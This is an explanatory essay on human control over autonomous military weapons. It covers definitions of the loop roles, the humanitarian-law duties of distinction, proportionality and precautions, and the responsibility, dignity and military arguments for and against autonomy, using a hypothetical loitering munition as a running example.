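# Human control over military AI and how to decide when autonomy is excessive

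## What human control over military autonomy means

Human control over military autonomy is the principle that people should make the decisions about using force in war, even where machines could make them. Weapons that can strike without an operator's approval have been in service for decades, but armed forces now build artificial intelligence (AI) into such weapons and into the software that helps commanders choose what to attack. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) describes human control as a recognised principle across several international initiatives, but says its content is unclear. Governments broadly agree that people must have enough control, but they have not agreed how much is enough or, therefore, where autonomy becomes excessive.

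### From finding a target to striking it

An attack on a tank, for example, begins with a search. Someone detects an object, follows it as it moves and works out what it is. If several objects turn up, someone ranks them and chooses one to attack. Then someone fires at a suitable moment, and the shell or missile has to reach the tank.

Designers can automate any of these steps while leaving others to a person. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) splits a weapon into four functions: mobility, navigation, targeting and the trigger. A precision-guided munition moves, triggers and sometimes navigates on its own, but a person picks its target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun is nearly the opposite, with motion detectors doing the targeting and people handling the rest. A single autonomy score would hide that difference, so lawyers and diplomats concentrate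 on the *critical functions*, which are selecting a target and applying force to it. A drone that flies itself home may be very autonomous without performing either of these functions itself.

Autonomous weapons select targets through a simple process, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radar reflection. The weapon compares the readings with a stored general description of a target, the "target profile", and a match triggers the strike. The profile can be as crude as the weight that sets off a mine. As a result, the person who switches on such a weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or where, or when.

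### Kinds of weapon, and the person's place in the loop

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials cite as Directive 3000.09, defines the term in essentially this way, and the ICRC uses a similar definition. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, but the Directive does not apply to them. A clearer example is the Harpy, which attacks radars. It is an early *loitering munition*, an expendable drone that circles over an area until it detects a target.

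A *semi-autonomous weapon system* attacks a target or target group that a person has already selected. With the American Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, the gunner locks the seeker on to one vehicle and fires, and the missile steers itself. The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a selected group. The Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type or model of tank. An officer who sends a weapon against the six tanks on a certain road has therefore selected targets, while one who sends it against any T-72 in the valley has not.

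Outsiders often cannot tell which class a weapon belongs to. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator performs the whole mission. But Bode notes that the company had earlier advertised the drone as having both autonomous and manual modes.

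A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to decide on. Project Maven, a US programme, is the best-known case. The ICRC treats such software as a separate subject from autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues instead that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap.

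Soldiers and engineers also describe a person's role by its relation to a loop of decisions. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves the attack. A person *on the loop* supervises a weapon that attacks by itself, and can stop it. A person *out of the loop* can neither approve nor stop an attack after launch. A Javelin gunner cannot recall the missile but still counts as in the loop, because the gunner approved that one attack.

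The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) equates "out of the loop" with full autonomy and "on the loop" with what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The Phalanx, a gun that defends US warships against incoming missiles, can track and fire at them automatically while its crew supervises. It is still an autonomous weapon under the US definition because it needs no further human input to fire. It is also hard to tell from the labels how much the person can achieve. Bode notes that operators of air defence systems often have only a couple of seconds to react, whether they are in or on the loop.

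A hypothetical weapon makes these distinctions easier to see. The example munition is a small explosive drone that searches 20 square kilometres for 40 minutes and attacks a vehicle its software recognises as armoured. Its flight time is realistic, since the anti-personnel loitering munitions that Bode and a colleague examined can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours.

If the drone has no link to an operator after launch, it is an autonomous weapon with the person out of the loop, because "armoured vehicle" is a class of target and nobody has picked out a particular vehicle. An operator with a video feed and an abort button is on the loop, though the weapon is still autonomous. If the drone instead has to send a picture and wait for approval, the operator is in the loop and the weapon is semi-autonomous. The airframe and recognition software could be identical in every version.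 If an enemy jams the radio, the operator with the abort button is out of the loop unless the designers made the drone break off its search when the signal fails.

### The legal duties of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has no rule that names autonomous weapons, but it applies to them as to any other weapon. The three duties that matter most here appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also regards them as customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty.

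*Distinction* (Article 48) requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian truck is one only while it carries troops or otherwise serves the enemy's military action. The example munition searches for armour because a version that searched for trucks would also find trucks carrying fleeing families.

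*Proportionality* (Article 51) forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker has to make this comparison before each attack, based on its particular circumstances. Destroying a tank beside a clinic can be expected to harm more civilians than destroying it in an open field, but the example munition's target profile contains nothing about clinics.

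*Precautions* (Article 57) require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. In the ICRC's reading, this duty may require an army to use a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, if doing so is feasible and would spare civilians.

The ICRC holds that these duties fall on people, who cannot pass them to a machine. Since an autonomous weapon selects its target after activation, the user has to judge in advance every strike that could happen anywhere in the search area at any time during the search. That is a lot to foresee with the example munition, because a vehicle driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in 40 minutes. An armoured car that was far outside the search area at launch can be in the middle of it, next to a bus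 queue, before the search ends.

Some governments read the law less strictly. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence wrote that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire on the basis of its own sensors, provided that the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. The ministry conceded that distinction and proportionality would be especially hard for a machine. *Killer Robots* (2013), published by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal controls on weapons, argues that this concession misses the point. The rules call for moral judgment by people, it says, so there is no definitive solution for better software to find. Testing a machine's accuracy could not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the law requires a correct result or a person's judgment.

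### How the principle took shape

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, which Firlej and Taeihagh call arguably the first official reference to human control, although the directive's phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this wording does not require manual control of the weapon. In April 2013 Article 36 asked the British government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Ministers had already promised that weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 added "meaningful" to give that promise some content. Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible would have to answer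 for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later wrote that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

States have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, and they set up a formal group of governmental experts in December 2016 (PAX, 2019). The CCW's *Final report* (2019) contains eleven guiding principles that the treaty's members endorsed that November. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people must remain responsible for decisions on using weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles do not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The members did not settle how much people should do, agreeing only that it depends on factors including the operational context and the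 weapon's capabilities. The Arms Control Association reported that they could not agree to start work on a legal instrument. The ICRC was still calling for one in March 2026.

### A rule about the burden of proof

One way to apply the principle is to treat it as a rule about the burden of proof, called the *preference for human control*. People keep a decision about force unless whoever wants to hand it to a machine shows good reason to do so. If the evidence is weak, or if people and machines perform equally well in trials, the decision stays with people.

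The preference is weaker than a ban because a good enough reason can override it. For example, Bode recounts that from the 1960s, designers automated air defence systems because they believed that operators could not react fast enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. That argument is specific to one task, in which the target has nobody inside it, so it does not carry over to the example munition, whose targets are slower and have crews. Its maker would need a different argument, perhaps that the drone must work where the enemy jams communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) mentions this military benefit for autonomous weapons in general.

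*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes a stricter rule. AI would play only a supporting role in all high-risk operations, including the deployment of autonomous weapons, and a person would always make the final decision. If the rule applied to each shot, it would rule out using the Phalanx in its automatic mode.

US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The approval rules in the 2023 Directive work a little like a presumption against them, though the Directive does not state one. Autonomous weapons generally need extra approval from senior officials, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against missiles and other objects are also exempt, presumably because the reasons for using them are already familiar.

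So far, "control" over a use of force has meant that a person with the necessary authority and information decided on the particular attack and could have stopped it. The word can also mean control over the pace and direction of military technology, which concerns who decides which systems get built, how quickly and for what purpose, and whether they can still change course. Operators and commanders have little say in these decisions. Governments, legislatures and the military leadership make them, and they also have to consider what their rivals are building.

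A country can have one kind of control without the other. After years of debate, a parliament might knowingly approve a weapon that no operator can recall. Or an officer might approve every strike even though nobody has decided how the arsenal as a whole should develop. Bode believes that something like this unplanned development has happened. Over decades, states designed and used air defence systems, loitering munitions and decision-support software in ways that made a reduced human role look acceptable, without intending to set a norm. Bode works from open sources, which are better evidence of what armed forces bought than of what officials intended, so the pattern in the systems is harder to dispute than the claim about intention, which is partly inference.

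The second sense became a current policy issue on 5 June 2026, when a US presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. The stated purpose, according to CSIS, is to keep pace with the technology. A yearly review gives officials a regular chance to direct how the technology develops, but they could end up with little control if they only revise the rules to fit whatever engineers have built since the last review.

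## What human control is for, and the case for more autonomy

To judge a policy on autonomous weapons, the officials revising it need to know what human control is supposed to achieve, which the term itself leaves open. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, criticizes most of the debate for focusing on who should exercise control and when, and hardly addressing why. The purpose of control affects how a system should be designed. An engineer who only wants fewer wrong strikes will put a person wherever trials show that a person helps, which may be nowhere near the final decision, whereas a prosecutor wants someone who knew enough to be found guilty.

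### Three roles for the person

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) derives rules for human control from three roles a person must fill. As a *fail-safe actor*, the person catches the weapon's mistakes before they kill civilians. As an *accountability attractor*, the person is someone a court can convict if the weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. As a *moral agency enactor*, the person ensures that a being capable of moral judgment makes any decision to kill, which protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians. Under these rules, a weapon must always allow a person to fill all three roles, so one that rarely errs is still unacceptable if nobody is answerable for what it does.

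The argument for the fail-safe role holds even if machines outperform soldiers on average, as long as machines and people fail on different cases. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite adversarial tests, in which researchers look for inputs that fool a system. In such tests, image-recognition software mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Recognition software has improved since then, but even a system that is better overall could make a disastrous mistake that any soldier would have spotted.

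To describe how much a person does, they adapt an earlier scale with five levels.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | A gunner firing a Javelin |
| L2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | A decision-support system that lists targets |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | The example munition, if it sends a picture and waits |
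| L4 | Software selects and attacks, but a supervisor can abort | The Phalanx, or the example munition with an abort button |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks without further human action | The example munition with no radio link |

People are in the loop at L1, L2 and L3. At L2 they compare candidates, but at L3 they can only say yes or no to the one the software picked.

### A high default, with exceptions

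Amoroso and Tamburrini would require L1 or L2 for every weapon unless states have jointly agreed on an exception. Their main reason is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a weapon might misread a battlefield, and wrong guesses harm civilians. They also worry about weapons that treaty writers did not foresee. If a treaty only lists what it forbids, a state can field an unforeseen design and call it lawful. Under their default, the state would first have to persuade other states to allow it. National reviews do not give the same protection. They think the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 came fairly close to their scheme, but it let senior officials override its limits.

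The Dutch government held that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. That may work for a bunker in a known position, but it helps little with targets that turn up during the operation, and it puts no limit on what the weapon does after launch. A ban on all autonomy would be too broad, because it would cover defences such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles and shells and which hardly anyone objects to.

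An exception would be an if-then rule that sets the required level of control according to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. L4 might be acceptable for purely defensive weapons that attack objects. L3 could be enough for targets that planners chose beforehand, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It could also be enough for people and crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. Features that make a weapon less predictable, including loitering, learning and swarming, require more human control, closer to L1. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out L5 unless the area and time of operation are so limited that each targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person.

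The British Brimstone missile is close to that line. In one mode, it searches a "kill box" that the operator has drawn and hits what it finds there. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that the missile makes the targeting decision in this mode, even though the operator must believe that the box contains valid targets to avoid wasting the missile. They contrast this with a salvo fired at a particular line of tanks, where the missiles only divide up targets that a person has identified. An early Brimstone had only the autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

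In populated areas, the example munition would have to meet L1 or L2, because it loiters and there are people inside its targets. Even the version that sends a picture and waits for approval only reaches L3. US policy is much looser, since it treats that version as semi-autonomous and exempts it from the extra approval.

The scheme's weakness is that it depends on states agreeing to exceptions. A Phalanx in automatic mode would break the rule until states accepted an exception for it, even though Amoroso and Tamburrini do not object to its use. They hope that offering exceptions would win over governments that want to keep such defences. But the CCW's members would have to negotiate these exceptions one by one, and in 2019 they could not agree to start work on a treaty.

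### Who answers for a wrongful killing

The accountability role of human control goes back to an argument in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system does not malfunction. It attacks for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks whom a court should try.

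Sparrow's first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. Killing people when nobody is responsible for their deaths treats them like vermin, and nobody could prosecute war crimes if there were never a culprit. The second premise is that nobody can fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill. The programmers may have warned buyers about the risk, and they cannot predict what a system that learns will do. The commander gave an order, but the order did not determine which target the machine chose. The machine could be punished only if it could suffer, but if it could suffer in a morally serious way, its own side would owe it the same consideration as a soldier, and there would be no point in sending it instead. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unethical.

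Whether anyone can be held responsible for what a weapon does depends on what it means for a machine to choose. Sparrow accepts that if "autonomous" only means "not fully predictable", launching the weapon is like firing artillery, and the officer answers for shells that land in the wrong place. Weapons in service in 2007 were autonomous only in this sense, and the example munition, with its fixed target profile, probably is too. The gap in responsibility arises with machines that revise their own aims or learn so much that their orders no longer determine what they do. Sparrow compares them to child soldiers, whom no one can fully control but who are too immature to blame.

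In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use that comparison to argue the opposite. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, and they think Kony and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, and negligent people are responsible for the results. This seems right, and it removes the responsibility gap when a commander launches a weapon recklessly, but it is less helpful in deciding who is responsible when a careful commander's weapon harms people.

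Other critics say that the careful commander has more control than Sparrow allows. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders have control over the harm their weapons do. On this account, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. Wood (2026) argues that a person can exercise this sort of control entirely in advance, by limiting where, when and against what a weapon operates. Similarly, someone who can set the office thermostat only in the morning still controls the afternoon temperature, and is at fault if the room is too cold when a sick colleague comes to a meeting. Wood assumes that the armed forces are trying to obey the law.

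Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that a commander has control in Himmelreich's sense only if the real battlefield resembles the one they had in mind. An officer might launch the example munition over an empty road that fills with refugees half an hour later. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so the officer could truthfully plead ignorance as a defence, and the engineers and reviewers would have similar defences. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke proposes handling this problem through the chain of command, which already divides responsibility among ranks. A state could also pay compensation whether or not anyone was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that compensation cannot replace criminal punishment, which condemns the act as well as repairing the damage.

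For weapons like the example munition, then, the size of the gap depends on how much the officer could foresee. That is a good argument for limiting them to short searches in small areas, but it does not show that every such weapon is wrong.

### Whether a machine may decide to kill

The dignity argument would apply even if someone were always accountable for the result. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) starts from the rights to life and due process, which make arbitrary killing wrong. The law on who may be killed also needs interpretation. To judge whether a civilian has joined the fighting, for example, a soldier has to assess how much harm the civilian's act would do, how directly it would cause the harm, and whether it was meant to help one side. Like Article 36, Asaro holds that the law requires a person to deliberate over such questions. On this view, nobody may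 delegate the decision to a machine, however well it performs. A person must make an informed judgment in every case, with enough time and training to do more than press a button.

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) argues more simply that how people die matters as well as whether they die, including how the decision to kill them was made. It applies the same concern to enemy combatants. Human Rights Watch adds that machines cannot understand the value of a life and that their algorithms reduce people to data points. Some CCW members have also made this argument, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018).

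One reply is that dignity is too weak an idea to justify a ban. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) points out that the word's moral sense is recent and that Magna Carta does not contain it. This is not much of an objection, since a recent moral idea can still be correct.

A stronger objection to the dignity argument comes from comparison with older weapons. A crew that shells a wood at night does not deliberate about any of the soldiers in it. If dignity requires a considered decision about each person, a great deal of lawful warfare violates it. Sharkey (2018), who opposes autonomous weapons, accepts that other weapons compromise dignity and advises fellow critics not to rely on the dignity argument alone. Defenders of the argument can still reply that somebody decided to attack whoever was in the wood, whereas when the example munition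 finds a tank, nobody has decided anything about that tank or its crew.

Some philosophers deny even this difference. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". If people's earlier choices fully explain what a weapon does, nobody has delegated a decision to it. That is plausible as a description of the machine, but a programmer who wrote a target profile years ago did not weigh the lives of the particular crew under attack, as Asaro asks. Whichever side is right, someone who has to approve weapons can note that, by the ICRC's account, the objection is strongest when the machine targets people directly.

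### Machines that obey the law better than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks the debate holds machines to a standard that soldiers do not meet. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* relies on a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or unnecessarily damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops thought all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

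Arkin expects robots to behave better in war than people do, though not perfectly. A robot need not feel anger or fear, and it does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, even at the risk of being destroyed. It can combine reports from many sensors faster than a person can. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore whatever contradicts the story they already believe. Experts think this contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some. Arkin's laboratory has worked on software meant to stop a robot from using force in ways that the law forbids. He concedes that "daunting problems" remain, including translating the law into code, telling fighters from civilians and making clear who is responsible.

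The survey covers only soldiers, so it isn't evidence of how well a machine would do. Some of the benefits Arkin describes also come from taking the soldier out of danger, which doesn't require taking a person out of the decision. The operator of a remotely piloted drone can also wait for a better view. Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, made a similar point in a 2011 speech that Asaro quotes, saying that weapons used from a safe distance often give people time to choose a target carefully. Arkin replies that remote operators have committed abuses too, and that distance can numb them to killing. The remaining argument for autonomy is that machines might make decisions without rage or tunnel vision, which is a serious argument if anyone can build a machine that reliably recognises civilians.

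Even then, Sparrow objects in *Robots and respect* that "better than people typically do" is enough only for someone who judges actions by their results, which many ethicists do not. The law also requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, so the fair comparison may be with a careful soldier assisted by a good machine.

The US government made a version of this argument in a March 2018 working paper for the CCW, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Its examples include munitions that disable themselves, software that estimates the civilian harm from a planned strike, and automated targeting that makes weapons more accurate. Only automated targeting could support a weapon that selects its own targets, since the first two leave that choice to people.

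### Attacks that come too fast, and broken radio links

The military arguments for autonomy do not depend on machines being more humane. Sparrow, who opposes autonomy, states them well. Weapons keep getting faster, and in some kinds of combat a person will not have time to decide. A missile flying at 300 metres per second that appears 15 kilometres away will hit in 50 seconds. At three times that speed it takes less than 17, and there may be several missiles. If the crew had to approve each interception, they could lose the ship.

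The example munition's operator is under less pressure. A tank at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 400 metres in 50 seconds, so the operator usually has time to look at a picture. Amoroso and Tamburrini also see some value in slowness, because machines that wait for human decisions are less likely to lead to a war that neither country intended.

The argument from jamming is harder to answer. An operator needs a radio link, which Sparrow calls an obvious weak point. Hills or the atmosphere can block it, and an enemy will attack it early because one success could disable every robot that depends on it. L4 has the same weakness. If armies insist on a person's approval, an enemy can protect its tanks by switching on a good jammer, and the defenders may die as a result. Sparrow expects that once one country has weapons that work without oversight, others will feel strong pressure to follow.

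Before accepting this argument for a particular weapon, though, an approver should ask where in the flight the link fails. If it fails in the last kilometre, the operator can choose a tank before then and let the drone steer itself to the target, much as a Javelin missile does. The drone has to select the target itself only if nobody can see the target before the signal is lost. The alternative in that case is for the drone to break off without attacking, so the approver has to weigh the consequences of a missed attack against the risk of a wrong one.

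### When the purposes conflict

Davidovic shows that a design can serve one purpose of human control and fail to serve another. If the purpose is safety, trials should determine where to place a person, or whether to include one. If it is legal responsibility, even an arbitrary assignment can work as long as it is clear. For example, an army could make one officer answerable for every strike by a weapon that the officer never sees. If it is dignity, most accounts require a person at the last step before the killing. Davidovic also lists two purposes that matter less in battle, obtaining the consent of the people affected and maintaining trust in an institution. Maintaining trust may require only the appearance of control.

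The sharpest conflict is between preventing deaths and having someone to blame for them. Simpson and Müller compare weapons with bridges. Society decides how reliable a bridge must be, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. If a bridge meets that level but collapses in a flood worse than it was required to withstand, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Similarly, if regulators set a tolerance level for a weapon, engineers met it and commanders followed the instructions, the weapon would still kill some civilians, and nobody would be to blame.

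Simpson and Müller accept this on two conditions. The enemy's civilians must face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. Reducing total deaths is not enough if some people are put at greater risk. If 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, 40 are expected to die. A policy that cuts expected deaths to 11 by making one million of those people five times less safe is unfair to that million. Another policy might remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest, which would leave 10 expected deaths and make nobody worse off. They think a good enough autonomous weapon is like the second policy, with one side's soldiers in the group that faces no risk.

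Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, operators who approve every strike wrongly hit 30 civilian vehicles, while the example munition on its own hits 10. Investigators can ask the operators what they saw on the screen, and will find that some were careless. If tests had predicted the munition's 10 errors and the commander followed the rules, there may be nobody to blame for them. Simpson and Müller would choose the autonomous version, provided that it also met their two conditions. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not, and they need to explain why being able to blame someone justifies 20 more wrong strikes. But the case for the autonomous version depends on error rates that nobody is likely to know before a war, and Simpson and Müller themselves call it a deep and difficult question whether such weapons would lower the risk.

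Sometimes a designer can avoid the choice. Software like Arkin's could block a person's order without being able to start an attack itself, which would prevent some errors and leave the person responsible for every strike. A system is worse than either of the two versions above if its operator has no real chance to intervene, perhaps because people tend to trust a machine's output. The operator can then be blamed for errors but prevents very few of them. Asaro considers it irresponsible to build such a system.

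### Where each purpose puts the limit

If human control is meant to prevent errors, autonomy is excessive when it exposes civilians to more risk than the best feasible design that keeps a person in the decision. This limit changes as software improves, and it can differ between a desert and a city. With the figures above, the autonomous version would be within the limit. If the risks were equal, the operator would keep the decision because of the preference for human control.

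If the purpose of human control is to keep someone responsible, autonomy reaches its limit when the person who launches the weapon can no longer foresee its effects well enough to be fairly blamed for them. A low average error rate is not enough to show that they can. The same drone might be acceptable for a ten-minute search of a closed valley but not for a 40-minute search around a town. A weapon that keeps learning after its tests would reach the limit sooner.

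Under the dignity argument, autonomy is excessive whenever a machine decides which person dies, however good its software is. The Phalanx is well within this limit when it fires at missiles. The ICRC's proposed bans cover weapons that target people, but the example munition is a harder case because its target profile describes a vehicle, yet the strike kills the crew. Amoroso and Tamburrini put crewed vehicles in the same category as people. On that view, the version without a radio link has too much autonomy even if it is used in an empty desert and never hits the wrong vehicle.

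## Describing what the machine decides and what people decide

Before applying any of these limits, an approver needs an accurate account of what the machine decides in a given use. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on new military capabilities at the Pentagon, describe autonomy as a spectrum. They would ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. That is a better question, but it has no single answer. For example, neither the Samsung sentry gun nor the Javelin missile is clearly more autonomous, because software handles different functions in each.

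### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale of automation comes from work on submarines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control the sensors and mechanical arms of undersea vehicles from a distance, and how much of that work a computer could take over. Their scale has ten levels. This is a paraphrase of the version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*:

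| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own rules call for it |
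| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The scale measures who makes the final decision on an action, so it shows little about how much the machine worked out beforehand. The example munition is at level 5 if it must wait for approval and at level 6 if the operator has an abort button. Without a radio link, it can neither report nor take orders, so it is at level 10, even though it only works out whether a vehicle matches its target profile. A program that planned an entire air campaign and recommended it to a general would only be at level 4.

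Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by separately rating the level of automation of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. The example munition gathers information by searching with its camera, analyses it by recognising armour, decides by choosing a vehicle, and acts by diving and exploding. The version without a radio link is highly automated in all four functions, and the version that waits for approval rates lower only on the decision. The campaign planner would rate high on analysis and fairly high on decision, but it would take no action.

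Designers can also use the model to choose a level of automation for each function. They should first consider how the automation affects the operator's workload, situational awareness, alertness and skills, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. However, Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with an earlier critic that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They report a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and real life. An approver can therefore use the four functions as a checklist, but should not expect them to predict an operator's mistakes.

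### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, concludes in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (July 2012) that defining levels of autonomy is not useful. In its slides, the board tells the Pentagon to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

It complained in part that the armed services had misread Sheridan. His levels were meant to describe how a person and a computer were interacting at a given moment in a mission. The services had treated them as successive engineering goals, as if a vehicle had one level and a higher one was harder to build. But a mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and the division of work between person and computer keeps changing. No single level describes a flight in which a surveillance drone takes off and follows its route automatically while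 people on the ground study the pictures, then flies itself home if it loses the signal.

The board also thought that levels led to bad designs. Engineers trying to reach the next level concentrate on the computer and neglect the displays and tools that its operators need. The result works well in the conditions they planned for and badly in others, so people have to fill the gaps. For example, planners had expected to keep 20 unmanned surveillance patrols in the air, but demand grew to 85 patrols flying around the clock. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support one patrol.

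The board wanted designers to replace levels with a record of who does what for each user, from the vehicle's pilot up to the mission commander, and for each phase of the mission. Designers would also have to state the trade-offs, such as how much ability to cope with surprises they had given up for better performance in familiar conditions.

The board wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy and worried that talk of levels fed people's fears, so there is reason to be cautious about its claim that people supervise every system to some degree. For the example munition, "some degree" could mean that an officer launched it 40 minutes ago. But the argument against a single level does not depend on wanting more autonomy. It applies less to the five levels that Amoroso and Tamburrini use, because those levels cover only choosing a target and attacking it.

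### How one weapon can fit several categories

Four months after the board's report, the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, which sorts weapons into categories. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is "intended" to engage only targets that an operator has selected, so a weapon's category cannot be determined from its hardware alone.

Tan illustrates this with the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with one another, so by some measures they are autonomous weapons. Anduril has advertised them as having an operator "on the loop", which makes them operator-supervised. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, and a drone used that way is semi-autonomous.

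The Directive partly accounts for weapons that have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. They generally need the same senior approval as autonomous weapons, and commanders also need that approval to use an exempt weapon in a way its exemption doesn't cover. These rules work only if someone has admitted that the autonomous mode exists. An approver could learn more by asking what would have to change for the drone to attack without permission, and who could change it. If a unit can make that change in the field with one software setting, only an order keeps the drone semi-autonomous, and a desperate commander may revoke it.

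A crew can fire some homing missiles before the seeker has detected anything, and the missile locks on to a target during flight. The Department of Defense still classes these missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. But the seeker may be unable to distinguish a selected tank from another that has just driven into view.

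Groups of targets are harder cases. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation, which reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The weapons are semi-autonomous because the formation counts as a specific target group. But the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan thinks hunting for them would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

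Such a selection goes out of date quickly. A tank travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so by then it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. The example munition searches only 20 square kilometres. If that area is round, a tank in the middle can leave it in about five minutes, and a tank that nobody selected can enter just as fast. The munition's software recognises armour but cannot tell one formation from another, so it searches for any armoured vehicle, even though its operator may have chosen six particular tanks.

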